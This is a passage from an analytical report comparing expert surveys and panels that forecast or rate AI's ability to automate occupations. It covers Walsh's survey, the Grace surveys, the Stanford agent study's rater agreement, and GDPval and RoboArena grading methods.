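
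Frey and Osborne then used the 70 labels to train a classifier, a program that learns which features of an occupation go with which label. The classifier extended the labels to 702 occupations, so each judgement at the workshop influenced the result for about nine other occupations.

The classifier closely reproduced the workshop's opinion of the original 70 occupations. The accuracy figures that Walsh quotes imply that it found 30 of the 37 labelled at risk and wrongly added two others. But these figures don't measure whether the workshop was right. If the group overrated robots, the classifier would have learned the same mistake and applied it to manual jobs that nobody at the workshop had discussed.

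Walsh treats the labels as forecasts for the next two decades. But according to Frey and Osborne's paper, the question at the workshop was whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the job's tasks, given enough data, which is closer to a question about present capability.

### Walsh's survey of AI and robotics experts

In January and February 2017, Walsh surveyed three larger groups, asking only for forecasts. He asked which of the same 70 occupations were at risk in the next two decades and, in the last question, when computers would match a typical person in most jobs.

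| Group | Where Walsh found them | Respondents | Mean number of occupations at risk | Median | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | Authors at the robotics conference ICRA 2016 and senior members (Fellows) of a robotics society | 101 | 29.0 | 29 | 2065 |
| AI experts | Authors at the AI conferences AAAI 2015 and IJCAI 2011 | 200 | 31.1 | 33 | 2061 |
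| Non-experts | Readers of the news website *The Conversation* | 473 | 36.5 | 37 | 2039 |

The roboticists were the most cautious, but the gap of 2.1 occupations between them and the AI experts was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.096). A gap of about 2.5 would have been significant with groups of this size, so a large difference between the two totals is unlikely. Individuals within each group differed much more, with a standard deviation of 10 to 11 occupations. Replacing a panel of typical AI experts with typical roboticists would have lowered the share of occupations rated at risk only from 44% to 41%.

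The gap is also the reverse of the OECD's, where the roboticists were more confident in AI than the other experts were. Both results could be right, since a person can rate today's robots highly and still expect slow progress, but it is at least as likely that neither difference is real.

Similar totals can hide disagreement about particular jobs. A roboticist who doubts that machines will automate manual work and an AI researcher who doubts that they will automate office work might each mark 30 occupations. Walsh published the totals but no breakdown by occupation, so the two groups may have disagreed about the jobs where knowledge of robots matters.

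The layout of the questionnaire could also have brought the totals closer together. Each of its seven pages mixed five occupations that Frey and Osborne's classifier rated likely to be automated with five that it rated unlikely. An unsure respondent who noticed this balance would have tended to mark about half of the occupations, or about 35 of the 70.

The gap between experts and non-experts was much larger than the gap between the two expert groups, and is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.0001). But the non-experts were not typical of the public. At least 85% had a degree, and they had clicked on an article about a program that beat leading poker players. The article went on to introduce Frey and Osborne's study of threatened jobs before inviting readers to take the survey, and reading it may well have made more occupations seem at risk. The non-experts' median of 37 is the same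 as the number the Oxford workshop chose.

In all three groups, people who expected human-level AI later tended to mark fewer occupations. This suggests that many respondents relied more on a general view of how fast AI was advancing than on what they knew about each job. That would help explain why AI researchers and roboticists gave such similar totals.

### Different conferences, different forecasts

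Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, found a clearer difference between groups of researchers. In the summer of 2018, they approached randomly chosen attendees at three conferences, none of them on robotics. ICML covers machine learning, and IJCAI covers AI in general. The third, on human-level AI (HLAI), combined meetings on artificial general intelligence, on biologically inspired designs and on linking neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The survey received 119 completed responses from ICML and IJCAI combined and 45 from HLAI.

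Respondents estimated what share of the tasks that people are paid to do AI could feasibly do now. The median answer was 21.5%, but individual answers covered the whole possible range. The median forecasts were 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

For the remaining forecasts, respondents estimated when AI systems together would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of these tasks, and when a single system would be able to do 90% or 99%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared the conferences using a regression that adjusted for differences in job, region and gender. For the 90% and 99% scenarios, HLAI attendees expected AI to reach that level in roughly half as many years as the others did. For the 50% scenario, they expected it in about two-thirds as many years, though that difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.061). HLAI attendees also gave narrower ranges of dates.

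Even so, a respondent's conference, job, region and gender together explained only 6% to 16% of the variation in the expected dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues made this comparison only for the forecast dates, so nobody knows whether HLAI attendees also gave higher answers about what AI could do in 2018.

Self-selection probably explains much of the difference. Researchers who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to attend a conference about building it than those who think it is centuries away, and they may leave more convinced after several days among people who agree. HLAI attendees may also have known more about general systems, but random sampling within each conference cannot separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of the beliefs that led them to attend.

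Some groups are also more likely to respond than others. Walsh describes a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013 in which 64% of the delegates from a conference on artificial general intelligence replied, compared with 31% of everyone contacted. These delegates made up 72 of the 170 respondents and typically gave earlier dates than the rest, so their higher response rate shifted the overall result toward earlier dates.

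It is less clear whether this happened in 2018. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report completion rates of 50.6% for HLAI and 37.5% for the other two conferences, but these don't match their own counts. Among attendees who gave an e-mail address, 45 of 120 at HLAI (37.5%) and 119 of 286 at the other conferences (42%) finished the survey. If the counts are right, HLAI attendees were no keener to answer than the others, and the difference came mainly from who attended. The counts also leave out people who declined before giving an address, and there must have been some.

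Overconfidence does not seem to explain the difference either. About a quarter of the experts gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% to at least one near-term event, such as self-driving cars arriving by a certain year. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues controlled for this in the regression, HLAI attendees still gave much earlier dates in the 90% and 99% scenarios.

### The machine-learning conferences behind the largest surveys

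The best-known surveys of AI researchers recruit participants through the conferences and journals where they publish. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited every author at two machine-learning conferences, and 352 people, or 21%, responded (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that another team sent to all 2,652 authors at the 2018 editions of the same conferences. The largest survey so far, in late 2023, drew 2,778 respondents from five conferences and a journal, a response rate of 15% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

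| Survey year | Survey | Venues | Robotics venue? | Judgements of AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | NIPS, ICML | No | Forecasts |
| 2017 | Walsh | AAAI, IJCAI, ICRA | Yes, ICRA | Forecasts |
| 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | ICML, IJCAI, HLAI | No | One estimate for the present, otherwise forecasts |
| 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | ICML, NeurIPS (the new name of NIPS) | No | Forecasts |
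| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | No | Forecasts |

Some roboticists publish at these general venues, but someone who publishes only at ICRA could not have been invited to either Grace survey. Grace and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their respondents represented machine learning and not AI as a whole, and suggested including robotics and the cognitive sciences in future. They concluded that their results would hold for experts outside machine learning because their respondents' median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI, 2057, was close to the 2061 and 2065 of Walsh's two expert groups.

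The surveys' different definitions weaken this comparison. Walsh asked when machines would match a typical person in most professions. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which ought to take longer. Machine-learning researchers nevertheless gave a slightly earlier date for the harder goal, so they may have been more optimistic than Walsh's experts. Grace and colleagues also note that groups of experts might still differ on other questions.

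When the survey grew from two venues to six in 2023, Grace and colleagues saw no notable effect on opinion. This is some evidence that an organiser's choice among general AI conferences may matter little, but it doesn't help them choose between those conferences and ICRA, a robotics conference.

### Folding laundry and proving theorems

Both Grace surveys asked when AI would reach particular milestones, some of them physical. The 2016 survey asked a random group of a few dozen respondents about each milestone. The table gives their median forecasts.

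| Milestone | Respondents | Years from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee | 30 | 5.6 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, without specialised robot hardware | 35 | 8.4 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades | 42 | 9.6 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 28 | 11.8 |
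| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 45 | 33.8 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 31 | 43.4 |

These researchers expected a laundry-folding robot to arrive in early 2022, four years before AI could write a good school essay. The order turned out differently. GPT-4 was passing academic exams in early 2023, while later that year a new set of respondents still gave laundry folding at least even odds of arriving within the next ten years. (Grace and colleagues kept every old milestone in the survey whether or not they thought AI had reached it, so the presence of laundry folding on the list doesn't by itself show that AI hadn't reached it.) The forecast for proving theorems was decades too late, since AI was already proving publishable results by 2026.

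The laundry forecast fits the idea that people outside robotics underestimate how hard physical work is, but roboticists would have to answer the same question to show that they would have done better. The same respondents also misjudged mathematics, which AI systems learned to do with methods from machine learning, the respondents' own field. Knowing a subfield well may help much more with judging its current capabilities than with predicting its breakthroughs.

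In 2023, respondents expected that AI would need 17 years to become able to install the electrical wiring in a new home, but ten years or less for every other physical task on the list. The five other tasks with forecasts beyond ten years concerned mathematics, AI research and working out the physical laws of a virtual world. When Grace and colleagues asked which occupation would be among the last for machines to take over fully, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by science and healthcare. Construction and repair work was not among the top five categories. Respondents may have been thinking of the work they knew best.

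Respondents to the 2023 survey also reported which area of AI they had worked in longest, so a comparison between subfields might be possible, though probably with a small sample. Each milestone received around 250 estimates. If one respondent in 20 worked mainly in robotics, only about 12 roboticists would have answered the question about laundry.

The wording of a question changed forecasts much more than subfield did in Walsh's survey, where roboticists and AI experts differed by four years. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of all occupations in 2116, although the two goals are nearly the same. One explanation Grace and colleagues suggest, among several, is that people think of physical manipulation when they imagine an occupation but not when they imagine a task. In another test, half the respondents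 estimated the year by which human-level AI would reach a given probability, and the other half estimated its probability by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34.

Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. This resembles the OECD's early rule of one year of development. Survey respondents estimated only when tasks would become feasible, but the definition could also be used to ask whether such a laboratory could build the system within a year, starting today.

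### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, has repeatedly surveyed the same panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 panel members as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

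These surveys go back to the same people each time, unlike the OECD's studies of reading and mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that this approach may help separate real changes of mind from noise. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the panel's first survey about how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies. The average for experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

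Murphy and colleagues compared four kinds of expert: computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. The differences between groups were small and rarely statistically significant, but individuals disagreed widely. When asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%. As in Walsh's survey, an expert's group was a poor predictor of their answer.

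These categories do not separate roboticists from other computer scientists or from engineers in industry. Choosing scientists by citations probably also favours machine learning and language, since papers in those areas are cited more than most robotics papers. The lack of differences between computer scientists and economists is therefore not evidence that a roboticist and a language researcher would agree about a robot's capabilities.

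Experts generally expected faster progress than the public, the reverse of Walsh's finding. For example, the median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. AI changed a great deal between 2017 and 2025, but the two surveys also sampled the public differently. Walsh surveyed readers of one article who chose to follow a link, while the institute weights its sample to resemble the American population. Murphy and colleagues also checked whether careless or confused answers could explain the gap between experts and the public. They compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and found that neither group consistently expected more progress.

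AI experts have so far predicted AI progress more accurately than the public. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

The panel's forecasts of artificial general intelligence do not cover robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. The make-up of the panel therefore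 affects both the forecast and the later decision about whether it has come true.

The institute has recently run several surveys on particular topics, including one on robotics. Its usual respondent categories allow it to compare computer scientists' answers about robots with those of economists or policy specialists, but not with those of roboticists.

One forecast from 2025 does involve machines moving through the physical world. The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the public's median as 12% and the baseline share as 0.27%. An expert in robot perception may know how well the cars handle rain, but the number of trips will also depend on city permits, the cost of each car and whether passengers want to ride in one.

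## The Stanford panel of language and agent experts on office tasks

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, a Stanford University team (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) had 52 AI experts rate what AI agents could already do in 844 tasks from 104 occupations. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of steps on its own, using software tools. The team left out physical work, which avoided a mismatch in the largest surveys of AI researchers, which recruited at machine-learning conferences but still asked about folding laundry and wiring houses. The team also asked 1,500 American workers in the same occupations what they wanted such agents to do.

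### How the team selected computer tasks

The tasks came from O*NET, which then listed 18,796 of them across 923 occupations. Shao and colleagues defined agents as unable to perform physical actions, and used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to remove work that such agents could not do. They used it to check whether each occupation mainly involves using computers, and then whether a worker could finish each task on a computer. They also dropped tasks that workers do less than once a month, which left 2,131 tasks (11% of the original list) in 287 occupations. The final 104 occupations are those in which at least ten workers responded.

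These rules would keep tasks such as an office assistant's e-mail and exclude those such as a metalworker's welding. They also exclude the paperwork in mostly manual occupations, because GPT-4o first classified each occupation as a whole. Some tasks remain ambiguous, such as the data entry keyer's task "store completed documents in appropriate locations", which could mean a folder on a server or a filing cabinet. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), a later comparison of agents and people, reused the filter, so any mistakes GPT-4o made carried over.

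### What workers and experts rated

The workers first described their jobs in a short spoken interview. They then rated tasks from their own occupation, skipping any they had never done. For each task, they considered whether they enjoyed it and whether they feared for their job, then rated how much they wanted AI to do it for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

They also rated how much they would have to collaborate with an AI system to do the task effectively. At level 1, the agent works alone, and at level 2, it needs minimal human input. At level 3, the person and agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At level 4, the agent needs human input to succeed, and at level 5, it needs continuous human involvement to function.

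The experts used the same five-point scales to rate AI's current ability to automate each task and how much human involvement was feasible. Like the OECD's panels, they did not make forecasts.

Experts who know the same facts can still choose different levels on the involvement scale. Suppose an agent can write an acceptable press release alone and a better one with a publicist. One expert might choose level 1 because the agent can do the task by itself, while another might choose level 3 because the partnership produces a better release.

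### Who the 52 experts were

Each expert had to meet at least one of three conditions:

- being a doctoral student who specialises in language processing, large language models or AI agents
- having a doctorate in computer science and demonstrated expertise in AI, language models or agents
- working in industry, with hands-on experience of language models and agents

A roboticist could have qualified under the second condition, but the rules did not require anyone from robotics or computer vision. The panel had 25 doctoral students, six postdoctoral researchers, six professors and 15 people from industry, including four from Google. Industry was much better represented than on the OECD's larger science panel. Most of the Stanford experts were early in their careers, which may matter little for a technology this new.

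Shao and colleagues recruited the experts by word of mouth, and 14 of the 52 were at Stanford. The OECD's recruitment produced a similar cluster in Valencia.

At least two experts rated each task independently, which works out to at least about 32 tasks per expert. The team used further reviews to ensure that the standard deviation of each task's ratings was at most 1.

### Krippendorff's alpha

The team measured the experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares their disagreement with what chance would produce. The percentage of matching answers can mislead, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of two categories, one of which covers 95% of the items. Two raters who guess in those proportions will agree on about 90% of the items.

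The formula is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between raters on the same item, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled all the ratings and dealt them out at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Raters who disagree more than chance would predict get a negative value.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case with two raters and ten yes-or-no items. Both raters answer No to five items and Yes to one, and they disagree on the other four, so *D*ₒ is 0.4. Between them they have given 14 Nos and 6 Yeses. If someone drew two of these 20 answers at random, the chance that they would differ is

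*D*ₑ = (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.442.

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095. The raters agreed on 60% of the items but did barely better than chance.

On a five-point scale, the result also depends on how the formula treats small disagreements. The nominal version counts 4 against 5 as a full disagreement, the same as 1 against 5. The interval version squares the gap, so 1 against 5 counts 16 times as much as 4 against 5. An ordinal version uses ranks. In an example from *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five people rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, and the same ratings gave an alpha of 0.48 in the nominal version and 0.76 in the ordinal one.

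### Interpreting 0.539 and 0.511

The Stanford experts' alpha was 0.539 for automation capability and 0.511 for human involvement, so they disagreed a little under half as much as they would have by chance. Both values are low by Krippendorff's own standards. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes him as saying that researchers customarily require 0.800 and that 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit for tentative conclusions.

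Shao and colleagues do not say which version of alpha they used. If they used the nominal version, many of the disagreements may have been between neighbouring levels, which would make the ratings better than they look. If they used the interval version, the experts were often further apart.

An average of several ratings is more reliable than a single rating. If the reported figures are interval alphas from independent ratings, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* raters is

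*k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α).

With two raters, this gives 0.70 for capability and 0.68 for human involvement. With four, both would be above 0.80. Two experts per task are therefore enough to look for patterns across hundreds of tasks, but too few to conclude much about any single task. For human involvement, the team assigned each task a level by majority vote instead of averaging. When two experts choose different levels, there is no majority, and the paper does not explain how the team broke ties.

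### What the extra reviews do to alpha

Alpha is meant for raters who work independently. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff warns that agreement becomes deceptively high when researchers choose raters from among close acquaintances, let them discuss the instructions or settle doubts by consensus. Recruiting by word of mouth carries some risk of choosing acquaintances. The other two problems could also apply, depending on how the extra reviews worked, but Shao and colleagues don't say whether reviewers saw the earlier ratings. They also don't say whether they calculated alpha before or after the reviews.

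If the researchers calculated agreement after the third reviews, those reviews probably raised it. Suppose two experts rate a task 2 and 4, and a third reviewer independently rates it 3. The average squared gap between pairs of raters falls from 4 to 2, although neither of the first two has changed their mind. When the first two experts happened to agree, nobody asked for a third rating, which might have revealed a disagreement.

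The limit on the standard deviation can guarantee a minimum alpha. Artstein and Poesio show that the interval version of alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of the variance within items to the total variance. A sample standard deviation of at most 1 means the variance within each task is also at most 1. If the ratings as a whole were spread evenly over the five levels, their total variance would be 2, so alpha could not be lower than about 0.5. The guaranteed minimum would be lower if the ratings were bunched around one or two levels, because their total variance would be smaller. An alpha just above 0.5 could therefore result as much from the limit as from agreement among the experts.

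The workers' ratings show how selecting tasks raises agreement. After adjusting for the workers' backgrounds and attitudes, Shao and colleagues found that differences between tasks explained only 5% of the variation in how much workers wanted automation. They then used the same answers but kept only the 238 tasks on which workers disagreed less and whose average rating was further from the overall mean. The share rose to 40.5%.

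Extra reviews are still a good way to improve the ratings, since an average of three opinions is usually better than an average of two. But only the alpha from the first, independent round measures how far experts agree.

### A panel from one area

A panel of language and agent experts is a sensible choice for rating tasks done on a computer. Unlike the OECD's work-task panel, the Stanford experts did not have to judge robots. Recruiting ten roboticists would have taken effort and added little to a rating of whether an agent can compile a budget report. Restricting the tasks to what the panel knows is easier than extending the panel to cover every task.

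The experts' fields do not match the tasks perfectly, because computer work involves more than language. The 844 tasks include interpreting engineering sketches, creating graphic layouts and predicting logistics operations. A vision researcher might know of a weakness in reading technical drawings that a language researcher has not seen, or of a specialised program that already reads them well. The study cannot show whether such specialists would have given different ratings, because the team did not recruit them as a separate group.

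A higher alpha would not have settled this either because, as Artstein and Poesio point out, two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. People who build agents may be too confident in them, just as researchers who attended a conference on human-level AI expected it sooner than others did. But agent builders also see agents fail every day, which could make them more cautious. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell which effect is stronger.

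The restriction also limits what the results show about whole occupations. The experts most often gave level 1 to the tasks of travel agents and computer programmers, among others, but these ratings cover only the computer tasks in the sample. An occupation that involves much physical work could therefore look much easier to automate in this study than it is.

### Where workers and experts disagreed

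Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9% of the tasks, compared with the 20% expected if both picked one of the five levels at random. Workers chose a higher level than the experts on 47.5% of the tasks and a lower one on the remaining quarter. According to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, the workers' level was two steps higher on 16.4% of tasks.

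The table shows the most common level in six of the ten occupations where the two groups differed most.

| Occupation | Workers | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Financial examiners | 4 | 1 |
| Power distributors and dispatchers | 4 | 3 |
| Medical transcriptionists | 2 | 1 |
| Lawyers | 3 | 2 |
| Public relations specialists | 3 | 4 |
| Aerospace engineers | 3 | 5 |

Shao and colleagues treat the level workers chose as the one they want and the level experts chose as the one that is technically feasible. But the researchers asked workers how much collaboration would be *needed* to do the task effectively, which is partly a question of fact. A financial examiner who answers 4 may want to stay in control, fear for the job, or know of a step the experts missed, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone. Workers may also ask for too much or too little human involvement because they know too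 little about AI. One mathematician called AI useless at the time, while an aircraft engineer hoped it would find engine faults that now take a lot of manual work.

The workers' wishes correlated only weakly with the experts' capability ratings (rank correlation 0.17). This is partly because people who do the same task want very different things, so the average of a few workers' answers is imprecise.

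The workers contributed knowledge that a list of tasks leaves out. An editor described making several passes through a client's document and exchanging corrections with the client. An art director described choosing pictures that fit a brand's style. Workers associated level 5 mainly with communication between people, while the experts also associated it with specialist knowledge. Some of the OECD's experts had proposed pairing experts with workers, but the team did not do this. It collected the two sets of ratings separately, so the workers' knowledge had no direct effect on the capability ratings.

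The Stanford study had more effect on a later benchmark, *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026). *JobBench* took duties that the Stanford workers most wanted to hand over, and people from the relevant occupations helped turn them into 130 tasks with files and scoring criteria. For reporters, O*NET describes one such duty as checking reference materials to obtain relevant facts. In the benchmark version, an agent has to reconcile several years of water-quality data with official guidance, identify the communities at risk and assemble material for publication. An expert who sees only the one-line description could easily imagine a simpler task.

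The best agent scored 45.9% on the harder half of the benchmark in May 2026. Claude Opus 4, a model from about the time of the experts' ratings, scored 21.9%. The Stanford experts had put about three-quarters of the 844 tasks in the high-capability zones. They may still have been right, because Li and colleagues chose demanding versions of the tasks and gave no credit for a chain of reasoning with one faulty step. But the gap suggests that the ratings depended heavily on how hard a version of each task the experts imagined. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) reduced this ambiguity by having evaluators grade AI answers to specific examples of thousands of tasks.

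## Panels that judge finished work and working robots

The Stanford experts had to imagine both the task and the agent that would attempt it, but two methods published in 2025 have raters judge real attempts. OpenAI's GDPval covers work done on a computer, and RoboArena, from a group of robotics laboratories, covers robot arms. Both rely on blind paired comparison, in which a rater chooses the better of two attempts at the same task without knowing who or what made them.

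Such trials address a narrower question than the one the OECD put to its panels. A success shows that AI can do the task in that set-up, but a failure does not show that AI cannot, because another system, or the same one with better instructions, might have succeeded. Experts making predictions can allow for systems the organisers did not test, while graders can judge only the work they are shown.

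### Professionals recruited by occupation

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited experts by occupation rather than by AI subfield. They chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of American GDP. GPT-4o classified each occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or non-digital, and an occupation counted as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, film editors, order clerks and registered nurses. A good score for nursing reflects a nurse's documents, not physical work such as moving a patient into a wheelchair.

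Applicants needed at least four years in the occupation and a record of promotion and management. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. None of these requirements concerned knowledge of AI. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants to write tasks for the full set, with at least five people per occupation. Those accepted had an average of 14 years of experience.

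For *GDPval*, each professional wrote a request based on their own work and supplied the finished product that a good worker would hand in. A 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues shows a request from a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The task is to use a list of steps and a file of screenshots to make an illustrated guide to booking accommodation for new members. The average *GDPval* task takes a professional about seven hours.

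At least three people, and five on average, reviewed each of GDPval's 1,320 tasks. One reviewer came from the task's occupation and checked that a colleague could do the task with the material provided. The OECD's panels had nobody in this role. GDPval's graders later judged 89% of the tasks well specified.

The selection probably sets a high standard for AI, because the human work came from a successful professional who chose a task they knew well. A typical office worker might have done worse.

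### Grading without labels

OpenAI scored the AI systems on 220 of the tasks and recruited more professionals from the relevant occupations as graders. Each grader received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, then ranked the products and explained the ranking in writing. Each AI model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt against the human product, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model (220 × 3 × 3).

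The graders could sometimes guess which product came from AI. OpenAI removed the models' names from the files but did not change their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders with strong views about AI could have let such clues affect their grades.

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They defined the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the gap between their scores. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected if both graders tossed coins.

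Krippendorff's alpha, which the Stanford team used, makes this easier to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap to expect by chance cannot exceed 0.5, so an alpha calculated from these gaps could be at most

1 − 0.29/0.5 = 0.42.

Both Stanford figures were above 0.5, perhaps because of the extra reviews. (Patwardhan and colleagues considered alpha less suitable because their scores are ordinal, but alpha has an ordinal version.) Raters did not agree closely even when they saw the actual work. They probably still disagreed about what makes a report good, since they also considered structure, style and relevance. They disagreed less about weak models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

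The disagreement makes the verdict on one report much less certain than the overall score. Even if all nine comparisons on a task always came out the same way, an average over 220 tasks would have a standard error of at most 3.4 percentage points. But when OpenAI showed other professionals some of the GPT-5 products that had lost, they rated the AI product better than the human one in 23% of their ratings. They called it bad or catastrophic in another 29%, and usable but weaker than the human one in most of the rest.

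Graders may also reward appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 did better on slides, spreadsheets and PDF files than on plain text, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that neat layout raised its scores even where the content was no better. The tasks differ between formats, so the scores alone don't show whether layout made the difference. Organisers could test this by giving graders the same content in a plain and a polished layout.

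### Scores since 2025

In the original study, graders rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's products as good as or better than the professional's, the best result of the seven models. The top score went to a competitor's model, which eases the worry that OpenAI designed the test to favor its own. The top score then rose quickly. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses a figure of 70.9% in December, and the 2026 poster reports roughly 74% for the best model.

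Epoch AI, a research organisation, collects scores from a public GDPval leaderboard, but OpenAI does not report a result for every new model. In October 2026, EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had given none for GPT-6 Astra. The testing company Artificial Analysis still runs new models on the 220 public tasks, but according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, it grades the results automatically because professionals are slow and expensive. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first in late 2026 with 1866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857. On the usual version of this scale, a 9-point lead means winning about 51% of direct comparisons. The margin of error is about 26 points, so their order is uncertain.

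These points compare AI models with each other, so they don't show how often Claude Opus 5.5 would beat a lawyer or a film editor. Replacing the professionals with an automatic grader also introduces a new bias. OpenAI's own automatic grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time but was less reliable on work by strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers.

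Two newer benchmarks recruit specialists for harder tasks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* describes tasks that take several hours in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, on which the best model scored 75.5%. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) cover 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, including chip design and biology. They reject choosing occupations by their share of GDP, and they leave out government, real estate and insurance. None of the 11 fields is a manual trade. The best model scored 12%. That result and the 74% on the GDPval poster are both scores for professional work, but they come from different tasks and scoring rules, so a ministry that quotes either one needs to say how the organisers chose the tasks.

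### Robots tested in seven institutions

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven programs that control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The evaluators worked at seven universities in the United States, Canada and South Korea. They all used a Franka Panda arm with a two-fingered gripper on a table they could move and adjust, with a camera on the wrist and at least one more beside the robot.

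Atreya and colleagues kept conditions the same only within each pair of trials, whereas earlier robot tests tried to reproduce the same task and scene everywhere. A central server chose two control systems at random and gave the evaluator only their network addresses. The evaluator arranged some objects, wrote an instruction such as putting a cup in a basket, and ran the first system. They then restored the scene as closely as possible and ran the second. For the next pair, they could move the robot to another room and invent a new task.

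After each pair, the evaluator gave both systems a progress score from 0 to 100, said which one they preferred and explained why. Evaluators could base their preference on anything they considered important. In one pair, both robots moved a computer mouse as instructed, but one dropped it and had to pick it up again. In another, neither robot put a cloth on a screwdriver, and the evaluator preferred the one that had left the cloth closer to the objects. In 11% of the pairs, the preference did not match the progress scores, often because the scores were equal.

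The evaluators made 612 such comparisons. They also ran the other five systems on every task, for a total of 612 × 7 = 4,284 trials, so that Atreya and colleagues could check the method.

### From preferences to a ranking

Not every pair of systems needs to meet equally often, because a formula called the Bradley–Terry model connects the results. It gives each system a strength, here written as *a* for system A and *b* for system B. The chance that an evaluator prefers A to B is

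*a* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose A wins 9 of 12 comparisons with B, and B wins 8 of 12 with C. Strengths of 6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly, since 6/(6 + 2) is 75% and 2/(2 + 1) is 67%. The ranking is A, B, C. The model also predicts that A would beat C in 6/(6 + 1), or 86%, of comparisons, although A and C were never compared directly.

Now suppose A and C do meet 14 times and win 7 each. No three strengths fit all the results, so the calculation gives the values that make the whole record most likely, which are about 1.7, 1.1 and 1. The order stays the same, but A's expected share against B drops from 75% to 60%, even though A and B have not met again.

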